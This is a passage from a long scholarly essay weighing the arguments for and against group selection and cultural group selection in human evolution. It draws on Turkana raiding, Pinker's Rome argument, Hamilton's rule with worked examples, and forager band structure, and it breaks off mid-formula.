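Pinker is right that these warriors are not like soldier ants. But punishment doesn't show that they fight only out of fear, since most people who never steal would not start if the police went on strike. In *Turkana warriors call to arms* (2022), Mathew analyses accounts of 54 battles, describes the raiding parties as voluntary, informal armies, and argues that Turkana institutions harness people's dispositions to cooperate. A need for enforcement can't settle whether a group resembles an organism, since honeybee workers police one another too.

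A larger problem for Pinker's test is that his main opponents make the same prediction. Proponents of cultural group selection expect people to fight under social pressure, because they think competition between groups spreads norms along with the sanctions that enforce them. The Turkana evidence counts against an inborn readiness to die for the group, but it leaves open why the Turkana have these particular norms.

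### Relatives, comrades and suicide attackers

Sceptics can use kinship to explain loyalty to groups. People are far more likely to feed, protect and leave property to relatives than to others, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Because people cannot perceive genes directly, they recognise relatives by cues, such as a shared childhood, which others can create artificially. This is how Pinker explains fictive kinship, the practice of treating non-relatives as family, as in brotherhoods, sororities and talk of a fatherland. He argues that these rituals would be unnecessary if "the group" triggered loyalty by itself.

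Soldiers are his main example. He writes that studies of their sense of duty find far more loyalty to a small circle of comrades than to the nation or army. He quotes the writer William Manchester, who remembered his fellow Marines in the Second World War as his family and his home. Larger armies have needed stronger measures. First World War volunteers expected a quick victory and a low risk of death. Once they learned otherwise, commanders relied on executing deserters and posting men behind the line to shoot those who would not advance.

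Turkana age-mates look like such a circle of comrades inside a much larger party, although they also do the beating. Fictive kinship identifies the feeling that makes a man risk his life, but the men he saves do not carry his genes, so the risk does not satisfy Hamilton's rule. Pinker suggests that his mistake of treating them as kin benefits the leaders who encourage it. A proponent of cultural group selection would add that it benefits the group as a whole, since armies that turn strangers into brothers may defeat armies that do not.

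Suicide attacks are the hardest case, because the attacker has no chance of surviving to collect a reward. Pinker argues that organisers must create special circumstances to get men to carry them out. He draws on Scott Atran's *Genesis of suicide terrorism* (2003), Aaron Blackwell and Larry Sugiyama's 2008 conference paper *When is self-sacrifice adaptive?*, and Bradley Thayer and Valerie Hudson's *Sex and the Shaheed* (2010). In his summary, recruits are generally men with poor prospects of having children. Peers pressure them, recruiters cultivate an illusion of kinship and promise rewards in the afterlife, and the attackers' blood relatives gain money and standing.

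The family's gain could in principle satisfy Hamilton's rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man could expect only half a child on average if he lived, and that the reward allowed his full siblings to raise two more children between them. Then *rB* − *C* is 1/2 × 2 − 1/2, which is positive. If he could have expected two children of his own, it would be 1 − 2, and the sacrifice would not satisfy the rule. The argument therefore needs two measurements, how attackers' prospects compare with those of similar men who never volunteered and how many extra children their relatives go on to have. Pinker gives neither. He does show that recruiters work hard to produce these attackers, which is weaker but still useful evidence, since it suggests that people do not volunteer for death as readily as bees sting.

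### Who pays for the punishment

If the threat of a beating explains why Turkana men fight, we still have to explain why their age-mates carry out the beatings. Punishing takes effort and risks a feud, and a man who leaves it to others, whom economists call a second-order free rider, gets the benefit without the effort or risk. If punishers lose more than they gain, for the good of the Turkana at large, then Pinker's account explains fighting without self-sacrifice but still needs self-sacrifice to explain punishment.

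Critics of the 2011 study reply that regional groups of age-mates are the basic units of a raiding party. On this view, the men who beat a coward are retaliating on their own behalf because he left them exposed. Defenders of the study answer that each punisher's personal stake is too small to matter in a force of several hundred. A calculation from Mathew and Boyd's averages supports them. If each man who fights adds an equal share to the haul, one more fighter adds 11 cows for 315 men to divide, so each punisher gains about a thirtieth of a cow by correcting one coward. Matthew Zefferman and Mathew have argued that free riding in warfare becomes a serious problem once a party exceeds about three dozen members.

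But a public beating may deter many men over many raids, and the burden on each participant can be tiny when a whole age group joins in. The review *Punishment* suggests that a punisher may also gain a reputation that benefits him. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* that even modest punishment can produce a lot of cooperation without any selection between groups.

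Mathew tested part of this by asking Turkana adults what they thought of fictitious warriors. They disapproved much more of a warrior who ignored cowardice than of one who punished it properly, and still more of warriors who punished too harshly or beat an innocent man. They also thought it wrong to punish a coward without consulting others, or for outsiders to punish him when that was his own group's job.

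These rules could solve the second-order free-rider problem, because a man who fails to punish risks his reputation. But Mathew found no reported case of anyone punishing a man for this failure. She suggests that such failures may be rare or hard to spot, or that subtler consequences are enough. If disapproval is enough, and expressing it takes little effort or risk, then punishers make no great sacrifice that sceptics need to explain. Sceptics still have to explain why the system of rules as a whole benefits so many people.

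### Where the norm stops

A Turkana herder may not raid any of the nearly one million Turkana, most of whom he will never meet, but he may raid a Samburu camp that is closer to his own. Handley and Mathew (2020) tried to explain this boundary in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*. They compare two hypothetical populations, one whose members may not steal from anyone who keeps the same rule and another whose members may not steal from relatives. The first suffers less theft, so it grows faster or attracts imitators. Over time, competition should extend cooperation to everyone who shares a culture, but no further.

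To test this, they needed a measure of how far two groups differ. Cultural *F*<sub>ST</sub> is the share of all the variation in a norm that lies between groups and not within them. For two groups of equal size it is

*F*<sub>ST</sub> = (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p̄*)² / *p̄*(1 − *p̄*),

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the proportion of the first group that holds the norm and *p̄* is the average of the two proportions. If 73 per cent of one people and 27 per cent of another hold it, *F*<sub>ST</sub> is about 0.21. A value of 0 means that the groups are alike, and 1 means that everyone in one group holds the norm and nobody in the other does.

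Handley and Mathew sampled 793 people from nine clans among four herding peoples of northern Kenya, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. Of these, 759 said whether they agreed with 49 norms about raiding, family life, crime, cooperation and customs that mark out a group. Nearly all of them also judged 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock. The researchers varied whether the stranger came from the same clan, another clan of the same people, or another people.

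*F*<sub>ST</sub> ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans or territories of the same people, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between peoples, which is far more than groups usually differ genetically. Cooperation fell steeply as *F*<sub>ST</sub> rose. The estimated effect was −20.12 on the log-odds scale, so raising *F*<sub>ST</sub> by 0.1 divides the odds that someone approves of cooperating by about 7.5, which would lower approval from 90 per cent to about 55 per cent. Differences in norms about raiding predicted cooperation best. Geographic distance had no significant effect, which Handley and Mathew take as evidence against the theory that people help strangers because their minds mistake them for familiar neighbours.

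The result is less decisive than the size of that effect suggests. Distance and cultural difference had a correlation of 0.93, so a statistical model can hardly separate their effects. Respondents also said what they thought was right, which may differ from what they would do at a well in a drought. More importantly, the analysis assigned the same *F*<sub>ST</sub> value, an average over all six pairs of peoples, to nearly everyone who judged a story about another people. It therefore mostly compares attitudes to one's own people with attitudes to outsiders in general, and gives little evidence that people cooperate more with outsiders whose culture is closer to theirs.

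For one pair of groups, the researchers did ask directly, and the prediction failed. Rendille respondents approved of cooperating with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, although their norms were closer to those of other Rendille. Handley and Mathew explain that the Rendille are few, militarily weak and dependent on Samburu friendship, and that elders may have shaped the norm through deliberation. This is reasonable, but a sceptic would explain norms in general the same way, as rules that people make and keep because they expect to benefit.

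In reply to that broader account, Handley and Mathew argue that everyone would also gain from a ban on raiding between peoples, and elders do try to negotiate peace, yet the norms still encourage raids on outsiders. They think only competition between cultural groups explains why the benefits of restraint stop at the ethnic boundary. A simpler possibility is that a ban works only where someone can enforce it. Age-mates can beat a Turkana who robs a Turkana, but neither people can discipline the other's raiders, and a people that gave up raiding alone would lose cattle to neighbours who had not. Self-interest could therefore also limit restraint to the ethnic group. Enforcement sometimes fails within the group too. *From Raiders to Rustlers* attributes much of the violence among the Turkana themselves to the Ngoroko, a permanent body of raiders that arose as colonial rule, firearms and other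 pressures weakened the elders' authority.

### Raiders as parts of a larger individual

Competition may have spread these norms, as proponents argue, and it has certainly had large effects in the region. Bollig's *Ethnic conflicts in North-West Kenya* describes five years of Turkana raids from 1974 that drove the neighbouring Pokot out of up to a third of their territory. But it is uncertain how far back such pressures go. Cattle raids cannot be older than herding, and Migliano and Vinicius, in *Hunter-Gatherer Sociality and the Origins of Human Normative Thinking*, find little evidence of warfare at the origin of our species and doubt that it explains why people first became so cooperative.

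Even a long history of such competition would fall well short of a transition in individuality. A bee that dies after stinging has no offspring of her own to lose, whereas a Turkana warrior hopes to come home with the means to marry. His companions' sanctions also appeal to that hope. Mathew's questions about her fictitious warriors included whether people would refuse to help them or marry into their families. Like the fines in the laboratory, these sanctions leave individuals to reproduce for themselves.

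It is also unclear which group would count as the new individual. A Turkana man belongs to a clan and to one of 18 territorial sections, and the clans cut across the sections. A woman who marries with bridewealth takes on her husband's clan, section and people. A liver cell, by contrast, belongs to one liver in one body for its whole life.

The differences between peoples are also modest. At most about a fifth of the variation in norms was between them, a smaller share than in the invented population of twenty animals. The raids do not show a people reproducing. The Turkana gained land and livestock at the Pokot's expense, which enlarged their territory but did not create a second Turkana people. To call that selection, proponents must hold that a group can succeed simply by growing, and the usual example of such a group is much larger than the Turkana.

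## The Roman Empire and whether "group selection" is a metaphor

In a 2012 essay in the online magazine Edge, Pinker uses Rome to argue against applying "group selection" to societies. He thinks the term is a loose metaphor in that context and adds little to what people have always called history. Rome began as one city among many in central Italy and came to rule most of the ancient Mediterranean world. Its rise looks like a clear case of selection between groups because its armies and institutions gave it an advantage over its rivals, but Pinker disagrees with that reading.

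### Rome measured against natural selection

Pinker begins with what makes natural selection a special kind of explanation. Genes copy themselves, and the copies compete for limited resources. Copying sometimes introduces errors, which are blind in the sense that they do not arise because they would be useful. Errors that speed up copying become more common, and after many generations the result looks designed although nobody designed it. Groups could evolve in the same way, he says, if they split into daughter groups that inherited their traits apart from blind errors, and if groups competed to make up a larger share of all groups.

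In his view, Rome did none of this. It succeeded by gaining territory, wealth and influence, whereas success in natural selection is measured in copies. He makes the same point about monotheism, which succeeded by gaining followers and power, not by splitting into more religions than polytheism. Rome's innovations were not blind either, because leaders and other clever people devised them to solve problems they could see. The success also belonged to the Roman Empire itself. For the comparison to hold, Rome would have had to split into new empires, each a near copy with a few random changes, whose descendants eventually outnumbered those of other empires.

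Without these features, Pinker argues, talk of selection only redescribes ordinary cause and effect. Steel-belted tyres replaced polyester-belted ones because they were better, and a theory of "tyre selection" would add nothing to that explanation. Nor is natural selection needed to explain why a river wears away soft rock and leaves hard rock behind. It is worth invoking only when many rounds of copying add up to a result that was not obvious from any single round.

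Pinker argues that group selection adds nothing to historians' explanations of the customs and institutions of successful societies. Historians already say that states with large tax bases, strong governments and effective armies expand at their neighbours' expense. Theorists who use group selection to explain human minds do make a new prediction, that people will readily sacrifice themselves for groups of non-relatives, but Pinker finds no evidence that they do. He points out that early states, which writers often present as naturally selected groups, relied on slavery and sadistic punishment, and that their rulers kept harems that left many other men without wives. The ant biologist Edward O. Wilson had written that groups of altruists beat groups of selfish individuals. Pinker replies that this is true only if slaves and conscripts count as altruists.

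### When helping the group also helps the helper

Pinker also criticises mathematical models of group selection. The biologist George Williams distinguished a fleet herd of deer from a herd of fleet deer. In a herd of fleet deer, each animal runs fast to save itself, and the herd's speed is a by-product. Citing the biologists Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner, Pinker argues that some of these models blur the distinction, because they leave out of an individual's fitness what it gains from its own group's success.

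A two-person game shows what he means. Each player has a baseline fitness of 1, meaning one offspring, and can give up 1 unit of fitness to contribute to a joint project. If each contribution yields 3, shared equally between the two, the contributor gets back 1.5 for the 1 given up. If each contribution yields only 1.6, the contributor gets back 0.8.

| Offspring of a player who | Partner contributes | Partner does not |
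|---|---|---|
| contributes, yield 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| does not contribute, yield 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| contributes, yield 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| does not contribute, yield 1.6 | 1.8 | 1 |

With a yield of 3, a contributor paired with a non-contributor leaves 1.5 offspring, while the partner leaves 2.5. But whatever the partner does, an individual leaves half an offspring more by contributing than by holding back. If half the population contributes and pairs form at random, contributors average 2.25 offspring and non-contributors 1.75, so contributors' share of the next generation rises from 50 to 56.25 per cent.

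Whether the contributor is an altruist depends on the comparison, though nobody disagrees about how many offspring anyone leaves. ProSocial World's *Clash of Paradigms* (2012), an essay by David Sloan Wilson, explains that theorists of multilevel selection compare a helper with the other members of the same group. They therefore call the contributor an altruist, and his kind spreads because pairs with more contributors produce more offspring. Theorists who follow Hamilton ask whether the helper ends up with fewer offspring than if he had not helped. The contributor does not, so they see him as acting in his own interest.

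With a yield of 1.6, the contributor loses 0.2 of an offspring overall and his partner gains 0.8. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours contributing only if 0.8*r* − 0.2 is positive, which means *r* must be above 0.25, the relatedness of half-siblings. Under random pairing *r* is 0, so contributing dies out.

The multilevel method divides the change in contributors' share into two parts. It first calculates how their share would change if the two members of each pair left the same number of offspring. It then subtracts what contributors lose to their partners in mixed pairs. The next table gives the changes in percentage points, starting from a population in which half contribute.

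| Yield and relatedness | *rB* − *C* | Selection between pairs | Selection within pairs | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, *r* = 0 | +0.5 | +12.5 | −6.25 | +6.25 |
| 1.6, *r* = 0 | −0.2 | +5.8 | −9.6 | −3.8 |
| 1.6, *r* = 0.25 | 0 | +7.2 | −7.2 | 0 |

The two methods agree in every row, including the one where cooperation neither spreads nor declines. In Hamilton's version, relatedness helps contributors because their partners tend to share the trait. In the multilevel version, it helps them by reducing the number of mixed pairs, the only pairs in which contributors do worse than their partners.

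Pinker's criticism fits the first row well. Someone who reads that cooperation there "evolved by group selection" may well imagine a sacrifice that nobody made. Tooby (2012), in *Genic Selection and Adaptationism*, a reply supporting Pinker, makes the same point with a lottery in which a one-dollar ticket returns a dollar on average and a four-dollar ticket returns sixteen. Four people with a dollar each do better by pooling their money, so no one has to act against self-interest. But in the 1.6 game the contributor does make a sacrifice, and the multilevel description of why the trait can still spread is as accurate as Hamilton's.

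### Two sets of books

According to ProSocial World (2017), Hamilton developed his rule to explain altruism without group selection. He fully appreciated that the two approaches were equivalent only after reading George Price, who had divided selection into selection within groups and selection between groups. Hamilton said so in a 1975 paper. ProSocial World (2017) described acknowledging the equivalence as almost mandatory in the literature by then.

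The equivalence is clear in the paired game, where a contribution has the same effect whatever the partner does. It is disputed where the effect depends on the partner, as when two hunters can bring down an animal that neither could kill alone. Some mathematicians argue that the terms of Hamilton's rule then lose any natural meaning, while others say that a more general way of calculating them restores the match. The argument about Rome does not depend on this dispute.

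If the methods agree, the choice between them is a matter of convenience. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich compares it to choosing coordinates for a satellite. An engineer could place the origin on a passing meteor and still get the right orbit, but the calculation is much easier with the origin at the centre of the earth. Henrich thinks group selection is the convenient choice when groups go extinct in wars or when people migrate towards richer groups. He thinks Pinker wants to ban a useful tool.

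He also gives an example of what researchers miss by considering only one group. An animal eats half of what it finds and can either leave the rest for a random member of its group or let it rot. In a population with only one group, selection favours letting the food rot, because feeding others raises their success relative to the animal's own. In a population with many groups, selection often favours some sharing, even when the groups mix at random every generation.

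Pinker's allies think the tool is mostly a nuisance. Richard Dawkins called it cumbersome and time-wasting. *The demise of group selection* (2012), a post by the biologist Jerry Coyne on the blog Why Evolution Is True, cites a count by West, Griffin and Gardner. They examined 15 extensions of Hamilton's theory of sex ratios to particular organisms, and all 15 used kin selection. This is good evidence about sex ratios, but it does not show which method suits war between human societies.

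Coyne also repeats the classic objection that individuals reproduce faster than groups, so cheats will replace altruists within a group before the group can benefit. Pinker concludes from this that self-sacrifice could evolve only if groups budded faster than their members had babies. The objection applies to the 1.6 game with random pairing, where both methods show contributors losing, but not to the game that yields 3. Coyne would count the remaining case, the 1.6 game with *r* above 0.25, as kin selection.

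Tooby guesses that most participants agree on several points, including that no trait can evolve if it lowers the average fitness of those who carry it, except through kin selection. He adds that nobody has established a clear case in humans of a genetic trait that selection within groups opposed and selection between groups favoured. He also objects to the picture of groups as one level in a hierarchy. A person may belong to hundreds of reciprocal partnerships over a lifetime, as well as to a family and to coalitions that cut across it, and each can favour different behaviour. Among the Turkana, for example, clans cut across territorial sections.

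### Selection among stable customs

Henrich's most important objection is that Pinker leaves out the case in which selection within groups has no net effect, so that any change comes from differences between groups. Pinker says that individual selection is enough to explain a trait that benefits both the group and its members, and he expects selection to remove a trait that does its bearers more harm than good.

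Suppose one village fines anyone who doesn't help dig an irrigation canal, and another fines anyone who misses a long and useless ritual. In both, complying takes 2 units of effort and the fine is equivalent to 5, so nobody gains by refusing and a migrant does best to adopt the local rule. Each custom therefore sustains itself, which game theorists call an equilibrium. If the canal village grows richer and takes over the other's land, or the other village copies its rule, the useful custom spreads, even though obeying it never left anyone worse off than others in the canal village. This is equilibrium selection, and free riding is not an obstacle to it as long as people keep collecting the fines. Boyd and Richerson stress that punishment and reputation can hold almost any custom in place, including a harmful one.

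Robert Boyd wrote in 2017 that cultural group selection is about competition between stable arrangements of this kind and does not predict that people will be altruists, so Pinker's search for spontaneous self-sacrifice cannot refute it. The search does count against older versions of the theory, in which people who copied the majority adopted customs that harmed them, and against writers who compare soldiers with ants.

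Henrich uses the same reasoning against the view that reputation makes group competition unnecessary. Reputation can enforce only what a society happens to admire. Leaving a tip of at least 10 per cent is nearly obligatory in American restaurants but would seem odd in Japan. A reputation-based account must still explain why societies admire different things, and why so many admire things that benefit the group. Henrich adds that if generosity were a habit left over from life in small groups, it should be equally strong everywhere or strongest where people still live in such groups. Researchers found neither pattern when they ran the ultimatum games in small-scale societies. Tooby calls part of this argument baffling, because an evolved disposition can respond to local conditions, just as people with the same capacity for language speak different languages.

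The economist Herbert Gintis rejects Pinker's prediction for another reason. In ProSocial World's *On the evolution of human morality*, he writes that people do not generally sacrifice themselves for a group. They uphold principles such as honesty because they care about their own moral worth, and they do not regard this as a sacrifice. Honest people may well feel this way, but they can still leave fewer children as a result of acting on their principles, so Gintis needs to explain how such principles survived. Equilibrium selection could explain it, since a society can make honesty advantageous to the individual.

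The theory also needs groups to differ. Peter Richerson replied to Pinker that neighbouring groups typically differ much more in their customs than in their genes, even when people migrate between them. Collins (2012), in *Labelling cultural group selection*, quotes this reply beside one from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who accepts most of the process Richerson describes but not the name "group selection". According to Dennett, the custom of cooperating and punishing defectors multiplies, not the group. He compares this to human gut bacteria, some of which multiply faster than others without anyone calling it group selection.

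### How fast groups replace one another

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson had tested whether groups compete often enough for cultural group selection to work, using ethnographers' records of small warring societies in New Guinea. Between about 2 and 31 per cent of local groups disappeared per generation, depending on the region. Most of the members usually survived and scattered to live with kin or allies elsewhere, so a defeat could end a group's customs without ending its members' family lines. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated that a single group-beneficial custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

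A rough calculation with invented numbers gives similar figures. Suppose that a custom protects groups completely, that a tenth of the groups without it die out each generation, and that surviving groups of each kind replace the lost ones in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/0.9 per generation. For the custom to spread from 10 per cent of groups to 90 per cent, that ratio must grow 81-fold, which takes about 42 generations, or just over 1,000 years. If a fifth of the unprotected groups die out each generation, it takes about 500 years. Real customs would spread more slowly, since the number of fighters, terrain and luck also decide wars.

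This is too slow to explain changes that happen within a lifetime, but fast enough to matter over the ten thousand years since farming began. Copying a successful neighbour's customs can be much quicker than replacing the neighbour. The estimate also counts against Pinker's claim that the theory adds nothing to history, because historians who explain why one clan defeated another do not usually calculate how long a custom would take to spread through a region.

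Henrich also cites the work of Peter Turchin, who models the growth of empires. In a 2013 simulation of Africa, Europe and Asia by Turchin and three colleagues, warfare favoured burdensome institutions that hold large societies together, and horse-based military technology spread outwards from the steppe. The model accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in where large states arose between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE, but only 16 per cent without the spread of military technology. Pinker could fairly reply that historians already cite causes such as chariots and cavalry. But the model also predicts where large states should and should not have appeared, which we can't learn from the claim that Rome had better institutions.

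### Designed customs

Pinker's point about blind errors raises the question of whether cultural adaptation needs selection at all. In the 1970s the fishermen of Alanya in Turkey were exhausting their fishing grounds and quarrelling over the best spots. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recounted in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that, after about a decade of trial and error, they settled on a system of allotting and rotating spots that benefited everyone and made cheating easy to detect. They could see the problem, and they fixed it without any rival village having to fail first, roughly fifty times faster than the New Guinea estimate would allow.

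Henrich answers that theorists of cultural evolution have never assumed blind variation or exact copying. Boyd and Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) contains 38 models, and in 19 of them the trait varies continuously and people can copy it with any amount of error. Some of the earliest models combined individual insight, random noise and learning from others, so that theorists could study how much each contributes. The philosopher Tim Lewens, in *Cultural Evolution* (2015), calls such theories "kinetic" because they derive changes in a population from the way its members learn and interact, and he distinguishes them from theories that explain culture by analogy with natural selection. A kinetic theory can be rigorous without being selectionist, so Henrich has shown that cultural evolution is ordinary science but not that every case of it is selection.

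Henrich argues that people have complex tools and techniques largely because they copy successful people, not because they work out why a technique is good. Copying the successful can improve a custom even when nobody understands why it works, and this resembles selection more than design. Customs about cooperation probably fall somewhere between selection and design. The Alanya fishermen understood theirs, but it is harder to believe that anyone designed the Turkana rule against raiding fellow Turkana with all its benefits in mind.

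Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues reported in 2019 that people in 60 societies regarded much the same things as good, including helping kin and the group, returning favours and being brave. If chance and punishment could hold any custom in place, one might expect moral codes to differ widely, so the similarity suggests that people choose rules with their benefits in mind. It is weaker evidence against competition between groups, because a long history of competition would also have removed many harmful codes.

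### The case of 2016 and its critics

Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016) set out the evidence for cultural group selection in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that publishes critical commentaries beside its main articles. They answered yes to five questions, and said that a "no" to any of them would send researchers to other hypotheses. Is culture an inheritance system that can evolve in a Darwinian way? Do people transmit the norms behind their institutions like other cultural traits? Do large groups differ enough culturally for selection to act on them? Do groups compete, and do their cultural differences affect who wins? Do people have adaptations for cooperation that cultural group selection explains best?

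The commentary by Ross and Atkinson attacks the third answer. Richerson and colleagues had relied on large values of cultural *F*<sub>ST</sub>, the share of variation that lies between groups. Ross and Atkinson reply that such values can arise without any boundaries between groups, if customs change gradually with distance. For example, in ten villages along a road, the share of people who hold some norm might rise by ten points from one village to the next, from 5 per cent to 95. *F*<sub>ST</sub> would then be 0.81 between the first and last villages, but 0.01 between the middle two. Villages mostly fight and copy their neighbours, so there is far less variation for selection to act on than the larger figure suggests.

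How much this matters depends on the place. The herding peoples of northern Kenya have real boundaries, and a rule that forbids raiding one's own people but allows raids on outsiders does not weaken gradually with distance. But even there, distance and cultural difference were almost impossible to separate, and few regions have data as good.

Max Krasnow and Andrew Delton, whose work on reciprocity features in the dispute over laboratory games, objected in another commentary that the five answers mostly fit facts everyone already knew, such as that humans have language, religion and punishment. They thought a thirty-year-old theory should have predicted something new. This criticism is fairer to the article than to some of the proponents' other work. Handley and Mathew, for example, made a risky prediction in their Kenyan study about where cooperation would stop, although the result had other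 possible explanations.

In *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection*, Richerson and colleagues replied to their critics that selection will operate on groups if the groups vary, if the variation is heritable, and if it affects which groups succeed or fail. The logic is sound, but Darwin's argument takes success to mean reproduction, which Pinker could not find in Rome, while proponents of cultural group selection also count growth and imitation.

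### What is left of the charge

Pinker's charge that group selection is a metaphor holds for Rome itself. An empire grows when it conquers its neighbours, but that does not make it part of a population of empires that reproduce and inherit traits. Calling the conquests selection adds nothing unless someone also counts something, as Soltis and Turchin did.

Pinker's objection to group selection does not hold for customs. Many groups can share a custom, copy it from neighbours or lose it when they are defeated, so researchers can count the groups that follow it and calculate how quickly it should spread. People can design customs deliberately, which makes the process less like genetic evolution, but less useful customs still disappear. Selection among customs avoids Pinker's dilemma because it neither retells the history of one state nor predicts that people are born to sacrifice themselves.

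Proponents of a human transition need more than this, because Dennett's reading, in which customs multiply and societies are merely where this happens, remains open. Replying on Edge, Robert Boyd and Sarah Mathew defended the idea of function at the level of groups by pointing out that a body is itself a group of genes. Variants at hundreds of places in the genome affect the shape of the human pelvis, and some genes in a body spread at the expense of others, but biologists still explain the pelvis by what it does for walking. They argued that the same goes for the cooling systems of termite mounds. But bodies have offspring, and termite colonies found new colonies. To extend the argument to people, proponents would need human groups that also reproduce, and they are more likely to find them among small societies that often split than in Rome.

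## Forager bands and whether they are units of selection

For most of our species' existence, people lived by hunting and gathering in small camps that moved with the seasons. Anthropologists call the people who camp together a band. *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers* (Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues, 2024) puts the average camp at 25 to 35 people, though it can double for a funeral or a seasonal glut of food. Bands sometimes split, and there must have been many thousands of them, so they are better candidates than Rome for groups that natural selection could act on.

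A biologist might judge whether a coral colony or a patch of aspen is an individual by asking whether it has a boundary, whether it reproduces, and whether it differs from its neighbours in ways that its offspring inherit. We can ask the same of a forager band. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, holds that individuality comes in degrees, and that the longer and more strongly selection has acted on a whole, the more of an individual it is. He argues that, to a biologist who knows the earlier transitions, humans do not seem to have completed one or even to be undergoing one, though he does not claim to have ruled it out. Two of his reasons concern whether selection could have shaped human groups, and the other two concern the marks it should have left on people.

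### Where a band ends

McShea defines an entity as a set of elements that are well connected to one another and less well connected to anything outside the set. A stick of chalk is an entity because its molecules bond strongly to each other and hardly at all to the hand that holds it. The connections need not be physical, so an online chat group is an entity while its members are chatting. Selection can turn an entity into an individual, but it can act only on something that is already an entity.

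Outside connections weaken a group's claim to be a unit. A clique at a party stops being one when its members start talking to the other guests. McShea thinks this problem occurs throughout human societies. A person may belong at once to a family, a workplace, a tennis club and a church, while families span villages and trade associations span countries. An army's chain of command is not the relevant kind of hierarchy, because sergeants are not inside captains in the way that cells are inside an organ.

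These examples, such as tennis clubs, come from life in a rich modern country and don't describe a forager band. Band members also live unusually close together. Hewlett and colleagues cite a study of the G/wi of the Kalahari, who spent almost half of the daylight hours touching someone or within arm's reach of someone. Foragers' homes have 2.3 square metres of space per person, compared with 7 in small farming communities. On any given day, a camp probably meets McShea's definition as well as any human group can.

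Forager bands look much less like units of selection when followed over several years. In 2011 the anthropologist Kim Hill and colleagues compared who lived with whom in 32 foraging societies. Men and women could each stay in the group they were born in or leave it, adult brothers and sisters often lived together, and most members of a band were not genetic relatives. Mark Dyble and colleagues offered an explanation in 2015. In their simulation, everyone tried to live with as many relatives as possible, but camps still contained few relatives when husbands and wives had an equal say in where to live. A woman who joins her brother's camp brings a husband with no kin there, and the couple may later move to join his sister. The simulated camps closely resembled real ones among the Agta of the Philippines and the BaYaka of the Congo Basin.

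If living foragers are a fair guide to the past, group boundaries were probably fuzzy even before farming. That is awkward for Stearns, who thinks that farming ended a time when people lived among close relatives, and that the transition may have stalled when group boundaries became fuzzy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of a band's members leave each year and people from other bands take their places. After 25 years, only 7 per cent of the original members remain, even if nobody dies. The band can still persist as an entity, as a body does while replacing most of its material, but this depends on what the newcomers do. If they adopt the band's customs, the band keeps its character. If they keep the customs they grew up with, the band's original difference from its neighbours shrinks at the same rate as its original membership, to 7 per cent after 25 years.

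McShea calls his judgements about connectedness impressionistic. He proposes that researchers record who interacts with whom, weight the ties, and calculate how neatly the groups nest inside one another, then do the same for cells in a body. He expects surprises, and says a family might turn out to be more of an entity than people imagine and a nation less, or the reverse.

### Growing, lasting and reproducing

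Selection can favour one thing over another in three ways. In the familiar reproductive mode, some individuals leave more surviving offspring than others. In the growth mode, the winner gets bigger. An aspen can cover a hillside by sending up new stems, and a faster-growing aspen will crowd out a slower one even if neither sets seed. In the persistence mode, the winner lasts longer, as when a single-celled organism survives a bad period by forming a hard cyst while its competitors die out.

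All organisms undergo all three kinds of selection at once, but McShea credits only the reproductive mode with building complex adaptations, from bacterial metabolism to the social organisation of colonies. Every offspring is a separate trial, so a reproducing population can test many variants at the same time. By contrast, a useful mutation in one stem of an aspen can spread only as fast as that plant grows. Something that only persists must wait for lucky changes to happen to it one after another.

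Selection among many groups can produce a useful institution much faster than chance changes within one group. Suppose the institution requires two changes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in a given group in a given generation. A single long-lived group would wait about 1,000 generations for the first and another 1,000 for the second, or 50,000 years at 25 years per generation. In a population of 1,000 groups, the first change occurs in about one group per generation. If groups with that change double in number each generation, replacing the others, they make up the whole population after ten generations. The second change then appears almost at once, and the process takes about 300 years.

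McShea doubts that human societies come anywhere near this. Societies do sometimes split, and colonial powers founded settlements that look a little like offspring, but he thinks most societies probably produce no daughter society and succeed mainly by spreading. His argument is about societies in general and is weaker for bands, which are small enough to split fairly often. But selection among bands also requires that some leave more daughter bands than others because of their customs, and a doubling in every generation is a very generous assumption. If bands with a better custom leave 5 per cent more daughters per generation than the rest, a custom that begins in one band out of 1,000 takes about 140 generations, or 3,500 years, to reach half of them.

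The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised a similar difficulty about foragers in 2024. Selection works best in large populations, but a forager community has contact with few others and so has few rivals. Communities also last a long time and seldom found new ones, so group generations are long. Yet people adapted quickly to new places. Sterelny noted in *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise* (2023) that people occupied most or all of Sahul, the Ice Age continent that joined Australia to New Guinea, within a few thousand years of landing there, although its climate, plants and animals were very different from those of the islands they had left. In the invented case, a single custom would have needed about that long to spread.

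A defender can make selection between groups faster by counting a group as successful when its population grows or outsiders join it. Sterelny replies that this is growth, not reproduction, and that having more cells does not make a large tree fitter. The comparison is a little unfair, since a larger tree usually produces more seeds, and a band that grows is more likely to split. Growth may well help bands reproduce, though this is much harder to argue for empires.

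### How much neighbouring groups differ

Sterelny thinks a more serious problem is that foragers have no suitable groups for selection to act on. The two candidates are the residential group, or band, and the ethnolinguistic group, which shares a language and customs and may include many bands. He argues that neighbouring bands are too alike, and that ethnolinguistic groups differ enough but do not act as units.

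How much difference is enough depends on *F*<sub>ST</sub>, the between-group share of variation that Handley and Mathew estimated in Kenya. When a helpful trait puts its bearers at a disadvantage within their group, selection between groups can still spread it if

*b*/*c* > (1 − *F*<sub>ST</sub>) / *F*<sub>ST</sub>.

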